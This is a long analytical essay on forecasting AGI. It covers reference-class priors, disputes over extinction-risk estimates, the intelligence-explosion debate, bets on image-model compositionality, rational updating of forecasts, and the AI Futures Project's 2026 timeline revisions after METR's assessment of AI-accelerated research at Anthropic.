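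Counting compute captures some of the change. In Davidson's more conservative scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3. At the growth rate of 3.6 times a year that Alexander reports, developers would have reached that level by the end of 2026, ten years early. With Davidson's central inputs and a start date of 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 10% if that growth continues and about 4% if it stops at 10²⁹ FLOP, where Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint. These estimates still don't reflect what the computation achieved.

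An appendix to Davidson's report shows how much partial progress can matter. Suppose AGI requires several independent abilities, and the chance of achieving each missing one follows Laplace's rule, counting from 1956. As of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20% with one ability missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. We can't learn from the prior how many are missing, but we might by studying current systems.

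Davidson says his framework is of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is progressing. METR's trend is therefore a better starting point for forecasting when AI will be able to complete year-long software projects than a count of the years in which it has failed to do so. The prior is more useful for AGI as he defines it, because nobody has a good measure of how much progress remains.

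### When each side brings its own class

Arguments about AI often turn into arguments about what AI is an example of. Some people point out that many technologies have been feared and that humanity has survived them all. Others compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change the economy. Still others compare it with the rise of farming and industry, after which economies grew much faster. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks whether AI is more like search engines or nuclear weapons, and allows that it may be something in between.

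The reference class of feared technologies is weaker evidence about extinction risk than it seems. Suppose it has 50 members and none caused extinction. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/52 chance, or about 2%, while starting from a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives about 0.1%. Both calculations use the same 50 cases, so the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. We also could not have observed an extinction in this class, because no one would have survived to record it.

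The reference class of growth transitions has too few cases, only two or so. The prior also depends on the period chosen. Davidson notes that American income per head has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which suggests that AI won't change the rate much. Yet several models fitted to world output over much longer periods predict that growth will speed up considerably this century.

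These classes are also useful for different questions. Electricity is evidence about how quickly firms adopt a technology once it works, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The Industrial Revolution is evidence about how large the effects could be. If a forecast depends on all three, it is better to split it into steps and choose a class for each than to look for one past event that resembles AI in every respect.

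A dispute over priors can be smaller than it looks. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that there are many possible decades, so any one of them has a very small probability, but this argument gives no figure without specifying how many decades to count. For AGI, which is an easier target than superintelligence, Davidson's formula gives a 1.3% chance in the five years after 2026 with p = 1/300 and 0.5% with p = 1/1000, both values of p within the range he favours.

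A forecaster should decide what belongs in a class before counting outcomes, and should search equally hard for failures and successes. Applying the same p to other technologies is also a useful check. If ten fields each began work on a transformative technology with p = 1/50, the formula would predict 1.7 successes in the first decade. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 per decade from the ten he had in mind, so 1/50 is probably too high as a general rule.

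The published forecast should show the results from several classes and give a reason for preferring one, so that readers who disagree can say which part they would change. A forecast of AGI by 2036, made before considering what current systems can do, might read: "I estimate about 3%, based on a cautious reading of research fields with an explicit goal. Other readings of that class give 0.3% to 8%. Mathematical conjectures give 4%, and two further classes give upper limits of about 5% and 6%. I prefer research fields because AI developers also have an explicit goal, and I use the cautious reading because the list of past projects omits failures."

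### Does extinction have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that this procedure fails for human extinction caused by AI. They accept that choosing a class always involves judgement. Insurers' estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, which is good enough for insurance. When forecasters asked whether Greece would leave the euro, they could at least look at failed negotiations or states withdrawing from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

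A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from their energy and frequency to estimate how often larger ones occur. They can then use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. We have no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar drew on, the median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

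They also argue that a track record can't show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show with a common scoring rule that the first is better. The number falls to about 100,000 if both answer the same questions, and to about 1,000 if those questions are all about events with a true probability below 1%. That is still a lot, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

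Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, especially policy that restricts what people may do. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, or to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. They favor policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

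The best reply is that a government still has to judge the risk even if it refuses to put a number on it. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, points out that "negligible" and "likely to increase" are claims about the same unprecedented event. A government with no basis for saying 5% also has no basis for saying that the risk is too small to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the direction of an effect is often easier to establish than its size, but deciding whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks requires some idea of the size.

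Hickman also argues that stating probabilities as numbers shows what people expect, and an error in her own example supports the point. She imagines someone who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that raises the risk to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the person's starting estimate. To be consistent with that estimate, they could raise the risk to at most one in 10,000 after the attack. The mistake would have been impossible to find if the person had only said "very unlikely" and "somewhat worrying".

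Her evidence from Ukraine is less convincing. The Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. That is a good result, but forecasters had earlier invasions to compare and an answer within weeks, which they don't have for extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% has little authority without an explanation, but some decisions do not need a precise figure. Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If it costs 0.01% of the loss from extinction, it is worth adopting at any risk above 0.1%, and both tournament medians exceed that. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1%, which is below the experts' median but above the superforecasters', so a government would have to decide whose reasoning to accept.

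## Judging arguments from general principles

A reference class at least gives a forecaster something to count. Some of the best-known forecasts about AI rest mainly on an argument, for example that an AI able to improve itself will soon leave people far behind, or that a system which only imitates text must eventually stall. Such arguments can be good evidence. Five questions help to judge them:

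1. What is the mechanism? The forecaster should name the cause in enough detail for someone to check whether it is present.
2. How much, or by when? "Eventually" and "far more intelligent" fit almost any future.
3. What would count against it? This should be something that could happen before the forecast date.
4. Can people check the premises separately? Five independent premises with an 80% chance each are all true only 33% of the time.
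5. Would the forecaster accept the same form of argument from an opponent? Anyone who dismisses a long chain of reasoning as speculation should also distrust the chains that end where they would like.

### Self-improving AI

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could start an "intelligence explosion". The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

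Chalmers's main premise is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and produced the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement.

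Bostrom's version is easier to examine because it has an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, I. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures follow if the AI and its human designers contribute equal effort at the start, the human effort stays constant and the AI's effort grows in proportion to I. The table changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

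| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises as √I | 13 months | 130 years |
| Rises as I | 15 months | 2,100 years |

Recalcitrance is clearly the deciding assumption, and the first doubling would hardly help anyone to estimate it.

Bostrom supports his choice with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that a doubling took eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit, not per doubling. With a doubling every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell about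 160,000-fold, which is close to Bostrom's assumption. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, which is the last of his five objections.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

He starts with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that a claim with a low prior needs strong support. Sustained growth of this kind is rare. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to a long period of accelerating growth, projected that the population would reach infinity by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. But the prior depends on the specific claim. The claim that AI will be "a thousand times more intelligent than people within two years" should have a much lower prior than the claim that it will be "better than people at AI research by 2040".

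Good ideas also become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad points out that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too. The reply is that there could be far more of them. In the chip industry, research effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. In a field like that, progress would speed up if every doubling of AI capability raised total research effort by more than 14%, and slow down if it raised effort by less.

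The third objection concerns bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to an explosion but a weak one to rapid change, since research at ten times the speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. The objection also depends on an estimate of the share that AI can't speed up. If that share is one-hundredth instead of one-tenth, the process can become up to a hundred times faster.

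The fourth argument concerns physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits would matter less if AGI arrived before they slowed progress, as Alexander expects in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Physics also doesn't limit AI to human level. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. This leaves plenty of room for improvement in principle, but we can't infer from it how much of that room engineers can use or how soon.

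Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computation behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computation have brought roughly linear gains. He asks his opponents for a metric that improves exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had found a plausible one. METR published a candidate, the time horizon, a year later.

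It answers the challenge as he worded it, but the result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Each equal gain in Elo, the chess rating, multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Comparing the horizon with computation is more informative. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year in the early 2020s, while the horizon grew 3.6-fold a year at METR's rate for 2019 to 2025. Tenfold growth in effective compute therefore accompanied about 3.5-fold growth in the horizon, which supports Thorstad. At the current rate, the horizon grows tenfold a year. If effective compute is still growing as it was, the two are now nearly proportional.

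Bostrom thought that superintelligence would probably take anywhere from minutes to years to emerge. Together, the objections seriously weaken the case for the fast end of that range, but they do much less to weaken forecasts of AGI by a given date. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

### Systems that do not really understand

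In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander reconstructs a general sceptical argument from the work of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to this argument, language models make ridiculous mistakes that anyone with an internal model of the world would avoid. They must therefore lack such a model, and they will remain deficient until somebody works out how to add it. The last step is weak because a system that lacks an ability today may acquire it through more training. It is also unclear from the argument when progress should stop, and at what level.

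In June 2022 Vitor, a commenter on Alexander's blog, turned this argument into a prediction with a date. OpenAI's newly released image generator, DALL-E 2, usually drew the right objects but confused the relations between them. For example, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it drew the astronaut in lipstick. Vitor thought this showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected a few months of research to be enough.

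*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt was for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

DALL-E 2 scored zero out of five. Three months later Alexander claimed to have won with images from Google's Imagen, but professional evaluators gave Imagen one. DALL-E 3 scored two in January 2024. In June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern, the judge both sides had agreed on, accepted the result.

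Vitor lost the bet, and the claim that the task was AI-complete was wrong, because 4o could do it while being nowhere near human-level at everything. But the optimists did poorly on timing. Alexander predicted a few months, and it took three years. On Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, and the answer was no.

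Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that it settled the larger question. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus found half a dozen new failures within an hour. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. It also failed on a longer prompt that Alexander tried. The bet is therefore good evidence against the claim that such prompts needed a new kind of AI, but only weak evidence that no limit exists.

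Marcus predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. The prediction has a date and a cause, but "easy" needs a number, because a determined critic could still find publishable counterexamples in a model that fails once in a thousand prompts.

LeCun uses figures to explain why he thinks language models are limited. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as in a body of text that would take 170,000 years to read. Anyone can check those figures, but it is harder to infer a limit on language models from them, because much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, people blind from birth learn to reason well, and developers can train models on video too.

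Researchers have also built tests of understanding. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) represented physical concepts as abstract patterns on a grid, so that a model could not just recall a familiar description. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, were about 40% behind people. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a test of whether predictive systems can apply what they have learned to a slightly different domain. In the examples studied, they mostly could not. These results are better evidence for the sceptics than a collection of silly answers, but a gap at one date isn't enough to show that progress has stalled. Newer models would show a stall if they took the same tests and remained just as far behind while improving elsewhere.

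### Yudkowsky's objection to Biological Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did and rejected her way of forecasting it. He argued that the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a mind requires at that level of knowledge. A graph of available computation shows only the first of these. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought that basing a forecast on the number of calculations the brain performs was no better, because machines would differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy.

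Yudkowsky cited a precedent. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Computers that fast arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 did. The rule is poor evidence, because a correct forecast made thirty years ahead would fit it too.

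His main positive claim was that researchers would look for cheaper routes instead of waiting three decades for the expensive one. He thought that if AGI came in 2040, it would use a method that Cotra did not know how to use. If it came by 2025, current methods might be enough, but then her forecast would be wrong anyway. Having more routes makes an early date more likely. For example, if two independent routes each have a 30% chance of producing AGI by 2040, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

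In February 2026 Alexander concluded that the new paradigm had not arrived. He counted only two changes in AI trends: a jump in the size of training runs around 2010, and faster growth in time horizons from around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering. He did not think the second was the upheaval Yudkowsky had predicted. But he judged the reasoning about several routes "basically on the mark", since deep learning had simply succeeded sooner.

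The LessWrong reply that rejected Alexander's defence of the anchors argues instead that the second bend is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. On this estimate, much of the progress came from a source that Cotra's model did not track. A commenter there objected that extra computation at the answering stage soon costs more than hiring a person, so it matters less in the long run than it seems to.

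The dispute is partly about the word "paradigm", but Yudkowsky also gave a more exact standard. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would overturn Cotra's calculation if it reduced the compute needed by more than half every two years. Algorithms have since become about three times as efficient each year, or nine times in two years, so he was right by that standard, whether or not the cause counts as a new paradigm.

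Another of his guesses did worse. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the exact GPT design would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Later models went well beyond GPT-4, but their developers had also changed the training, so these models don't clearly show whether the original design would have levelled off.

In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy also turns Yudkowsky's argument against him. It points out that if Moravec had reasoned in 1988 that "engineers will find something cheaper," he would have expected AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and he separates his claim that biological estimates reveal very little about when AGI will arrive from his own expectation of an earlier date. The dialogue supports the claim much better than the expectation. Alexander remarked in *Biological Anchors*, his original review of Cotra's report, that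 Yudkowsky offered few numbers for the earlier date beyond a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

### Who has the burden of proof

Many people respond to forecasts of AGI by saying that such a wild claim needs excellent evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to quantify this reaction. He estimated a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had produced several of the reports he relied on.

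There have been hundreds or thousands of centuries and there may be many more, which suggests a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most important, or far lower if civilisation lasts for billions of years. Karnofsky argued for about 1 in 1,000, because technology has only recently begun to build on itself quickly and any lasting expansion into space would probably begin fairly early. Raising 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 175, and raising it to 30% takes about 430. On the narrower question of AGI by 2036, he started from Davidson's 8% and arrived at just over 10%, which takes a ratio of only 1.3.

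Karnofsky also weighed the conflicting evidence from economic history. He cited a long-run model in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065, but the steady growth of the last two centuries made him especially sceptical of dates before 2036.

He also warned against rules so general that people living in the most important century would use them to conclude that they were not. This is a fair answer to someone who refuses to look at evidence, but not to Thorstad, who asks for strong evidence and would presumably accept it. The two disagree about how low the prior is, and they are also judging different claims.

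A stricter position, drawing on Hume, holds that people learn what causes what only from experience. On this view, nobody can work out by reasoning alone how a superintelligence would behave, so researchers should concentrate on experiments with existing systems and be less certain about everything else. This objection clearly applies to Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who has been isolated since 1956. Experiments are certainly better where possible, but the same standard counts against anyone who is confident, without experiments, that a superintelligence would be harmless.

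By 2026 forecasters had much more evidence to work with. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) argues that people who distrust speculation should no longer favour long timelines. These people used to object that forecasts relied on hunches and fragile chains of argument. Now the time horizon and AI companies' revenue are both growing fast, and Schubert puts the burden of proof on those who expect a dramatic slowdown.

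Yarrow Bouchard objected in the comments that the revenue is also compatible with a bubble, or with useful but narrow AI. She called extending a trend without explaining its cause "mysticism". By that method, a car that keeps accelerating will eventually pass the speed of light. Another commenter, JoshYou, replied that the growth was almost unprecedented, since Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter and was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year. He did not expect that pace to last, and it can't, because tripling every quarter would push the company's annual revenue above the output of the world economy in under two years.

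Bouchard is right to ask for a cause, but anyone who expects the growth to stop soon needs one as well. Schubert makes a good case that short timelines are no longer just speculation. His case that sceptics now carry the whole burden of proof is weaker, because we can't tell from revenue whether the technology will become general. His own survey evidence also counts against it. Economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans at research and coding by 2030. Schubert doubts that they had thought the scenario through, but one commenter noted that they may expect AGI to have modest effects.

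Both sides also have a stock explanation for why their opponents are wrong. Sceptics blame hype. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, refers to "exponential blindness", the habit of underestimating fast growth. These explanations may be true of some people, but they don't help to estimate a growth rate. It is more useful to ask each side for its prior and the likelihood ratio it gives to the new evidence.

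### Uncertainty as a reason to expect nothing unusual

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a mistake that Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Someone notices that a forecast could be wrong, concludes that the future is uncertain, and goes on believing that nothing unusual will happen. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction, and AI was progressing faster than Cotra had forecast.

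Greater uncertainty can make both early and late dates for AGI more likely. Suppose a forecaster's dates follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. The chance of AGI before 2032 is then about 7%. A critic persuades the forecaster that the method is unreliable, so the forecaster doubles the standard deviation to 24 years but keeps the centre at 2050. The chance of AGI before 2032 rises to about 23%. The chance of a date after 2068 rises by the same amount, so the criticism isn't a reason to relax or panic.

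The same goes for very low estimates of risk. Someone who sees a 10% chance of later having good reason to put a risk at 5% can't consistently put it below 0.5% today.

Uncertainty sometimes justifies returning to the ordinary expectation. If the only evidence that a lottery ticket will win is a dream, and we doubt the dream, we should go back to the ticket's odds. This works because we can calculate those odds. We can't do the same for AI, so a forecast that nothing unusual will happen also needs a prior that someone has justified.

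### Rewriting a vague argument

"AI is just pattern matching, so it will hit a wall" is a good example to repair. *Against LLM Reductionism* warns that phrases like "just pattern matching" lead readers to several different beliefs, such as that models only memorise, that they never infer rules, or that they aren't getting better at tasks unlike their training data. Each would need its own test. A sceptic who meant the last one, and wanted to apply it to pictures, could write:

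"Image models learn which arrangements of objects are common and fall back on them when a prompt asks for something unusual. More training data will not fix this by the end of 2027. In December 2027, someone who doesn't work for an AI company will write 100 new prompts, each specifying eight relations between objects. Half will describe ordinary scenes and half very unusual ones. The best public model will get one attempt at each prompt and can use any tools that come with it. I give a 70% chance that it gets every detail right in at least 40 of the 50 ordinary scenes but in fewer than 25 of the unusual ones. If it gets at least 40 of the unusual ones right, I will withdraw the claim."

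The ordinary scenes test the sceptic's explanation for the failure. If the model fails on those as well, long prompts are the problem, and the sceptic was right that the model would fail but wrong about why. Even if the sceptic is right about both, the result applies only to pictures. To argue from it that AI research will stall, the sceptic would have to name a research task that depends on the same ability and test that too.

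## Checking whether the forecast moves with the evidence

In the rewritten forecast about image models, the sceptic names a result that would make them withdraw it. Few forecasters are that explicit, but those who publish regularly usually leave enough of a record to test. An evaluator can look up what the forecaster said would change the forecast, find out what happened next, and check whether the forecast moved by a fitting amount, since moving too far is as much a failure as not moving.

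### Revisions should not be predictable

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Anyone who expects their forecast to rise on average already has a reason to raise it now. For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance before reading a report on how fast AI is progressing, the weighted average of the probabilities they might hold after reading it should also be 30%.

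| What the report finds | Chance of this finding | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 10% | 60% |
| Moderate progress | 40% | 35% |
| Slow progress | 50% | 20% |

The weighted average is 6% + 14% + 10% = 30%, so these plans are consistent. A forecaster who would go to 60% after a fast result but stay at 30% after either of the others would average 33% rather than 30%, and is ignoring evidence against the forecast.

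A forecaster can follow the rule and still expect most revisions to go in one direction. For example, someone at 80% may have a 90% chance of rising to 85%, as long as there is also a 10% chance of falling to 35%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to fear of AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people, himself included, became much more worried whenever a better model came out, even if they had expected better models. If we can already predict that AI will improve a great deal, he argued, we should be as worried now as we expect to be when we see it. Someone who puts the risk at 2% but is sure they would say 10% after trying the models of 2030 should say 10% today. Likewise, someone who expects a disappointing model to calm them down should be less worried now.

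Median dates do not have to follow the rule. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always about 14 years, so the median date moves a year later for every year in which nothing happens. A forecaster who keeps delaying the date in this way isn't necessarily making excuses, because the small chance each year that the event happens much earlier than the median date offsets the delays. It is therefore better to test the forecast probability that an event happens by a fixed date.

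### How much movement to expect

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a rational forecast should move in total, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Take every revision until the question resolves, including the final jump to 0 or 1, square each one and add them up. For a forecast that starts at p, the expected total is

p(1 − p)

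Since no revision is predictable from earlier ones, the revisions are uncorrelated, and the expected sum of their squares equals the expected square of the whole change. The whole change is 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so its expected square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

If a forecast starts at 20%, the squares of its changes should add up to an average of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 by the time the question resolves. If it rises to 60%, falls back to 20% and rises to 60% again, the squares add up to 3 × 0.4² = 0.48, which is three times the expected total. From 60%, the forecaster should expect another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before the question resolves.

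A rational forecaster can still produce this record without overreacting, because 0.16 is only an average. The chance that a rational forecast rises from 20% to 60% is at most 1/3, the chance that it then falls back to 20% is at most 1/2, and the chance that it returns to 60% is again at most 1/3, so the whole pattern has at most a 1 in 18 chance. With several dozen people publishing AI forecasts, we should expect a few such records, and a critic looking for an erratic forecaster will probably find one. Averaging over many questions makes the test much stronger, and Augenblick and Rabin applied it to large sets of forecasts and market prices.

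The test also doesn't detect a forecaster who ignores evidence. If a calibrated forecaster says 20% and doesn't revise it until the answer is known, the squared revisions total 0.64 one time in five and 0.04 otherwise, which averages exactly 0.16. To detect this, we have to compare individual revisions with the evidence behind them.

### The AI Futures Project from December to August

The AI Futures Project is useful for checking whether forecasts move with the evidence because it revises its forecasts every few months and publishes its reasons. After criticism of its original *AI 2027* timelines model, it released a new one in December 2025 and changed the main milestone to the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

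*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After adding METR's new task suite and its results for three new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

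Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on whether Kokotajlo's 18-month revision was the right size. If the 80% horizon was about an hour at the start of 2026, reaching three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year at the new rate takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. That is 25 months sooner, so his revision was, if anything, restrained. The 18 and 25 months should not match exactly, because the project's model also includes AI speeding up AI research.

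Most of the change comes from the doubling time, which alone moves the forecast 19 months earlier. Lowering the requirement moves it only about nine months earlier, but that adjustment has weaker support. Opus 4.6 had already affected the forecast through METR's measurements, so adjusting the forecast again because the model seemed impressive may count some of the evidence twice.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to AI company researchers who still expected automated research soon. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did must count slightly in favour. This applies the no-predictable-revision rule. The weight should be small because some researchers would probably hold this view whether or not an automated coder was possible by 2029.

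In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. They had added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that these gave him nearly the same date as the forecast based on time horizon. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three by judgement. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

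The August inputs also show what evidence should have moved the forecast. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 4 in April, and the August update gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months based on their surveys. Starting from a speed-up of 4 in August and using that doubling time gives the end of May 2027. Good evidence that the staff were not exaggerating could therefore have made his date a year earlier.

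### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence of roughly this kind arrived on 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

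The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

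METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. For a forecast of AI automating AI research, this share matters as much as the total. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this guess. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version, despite working at METR.

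Cotra explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up in research. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to work about four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Keeping up the new pace as good ideas run out takes even more, perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff had informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra thought matched surprisingly well.

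The finding was not entirely new. In a document released in August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version of that document. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not see these figures in August, but Mowshowitz points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate of at least 1.5, six weeks before METR's assessment.

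### How the project used the new estimate

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focused on when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now every forecaster in the group thought it would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change.

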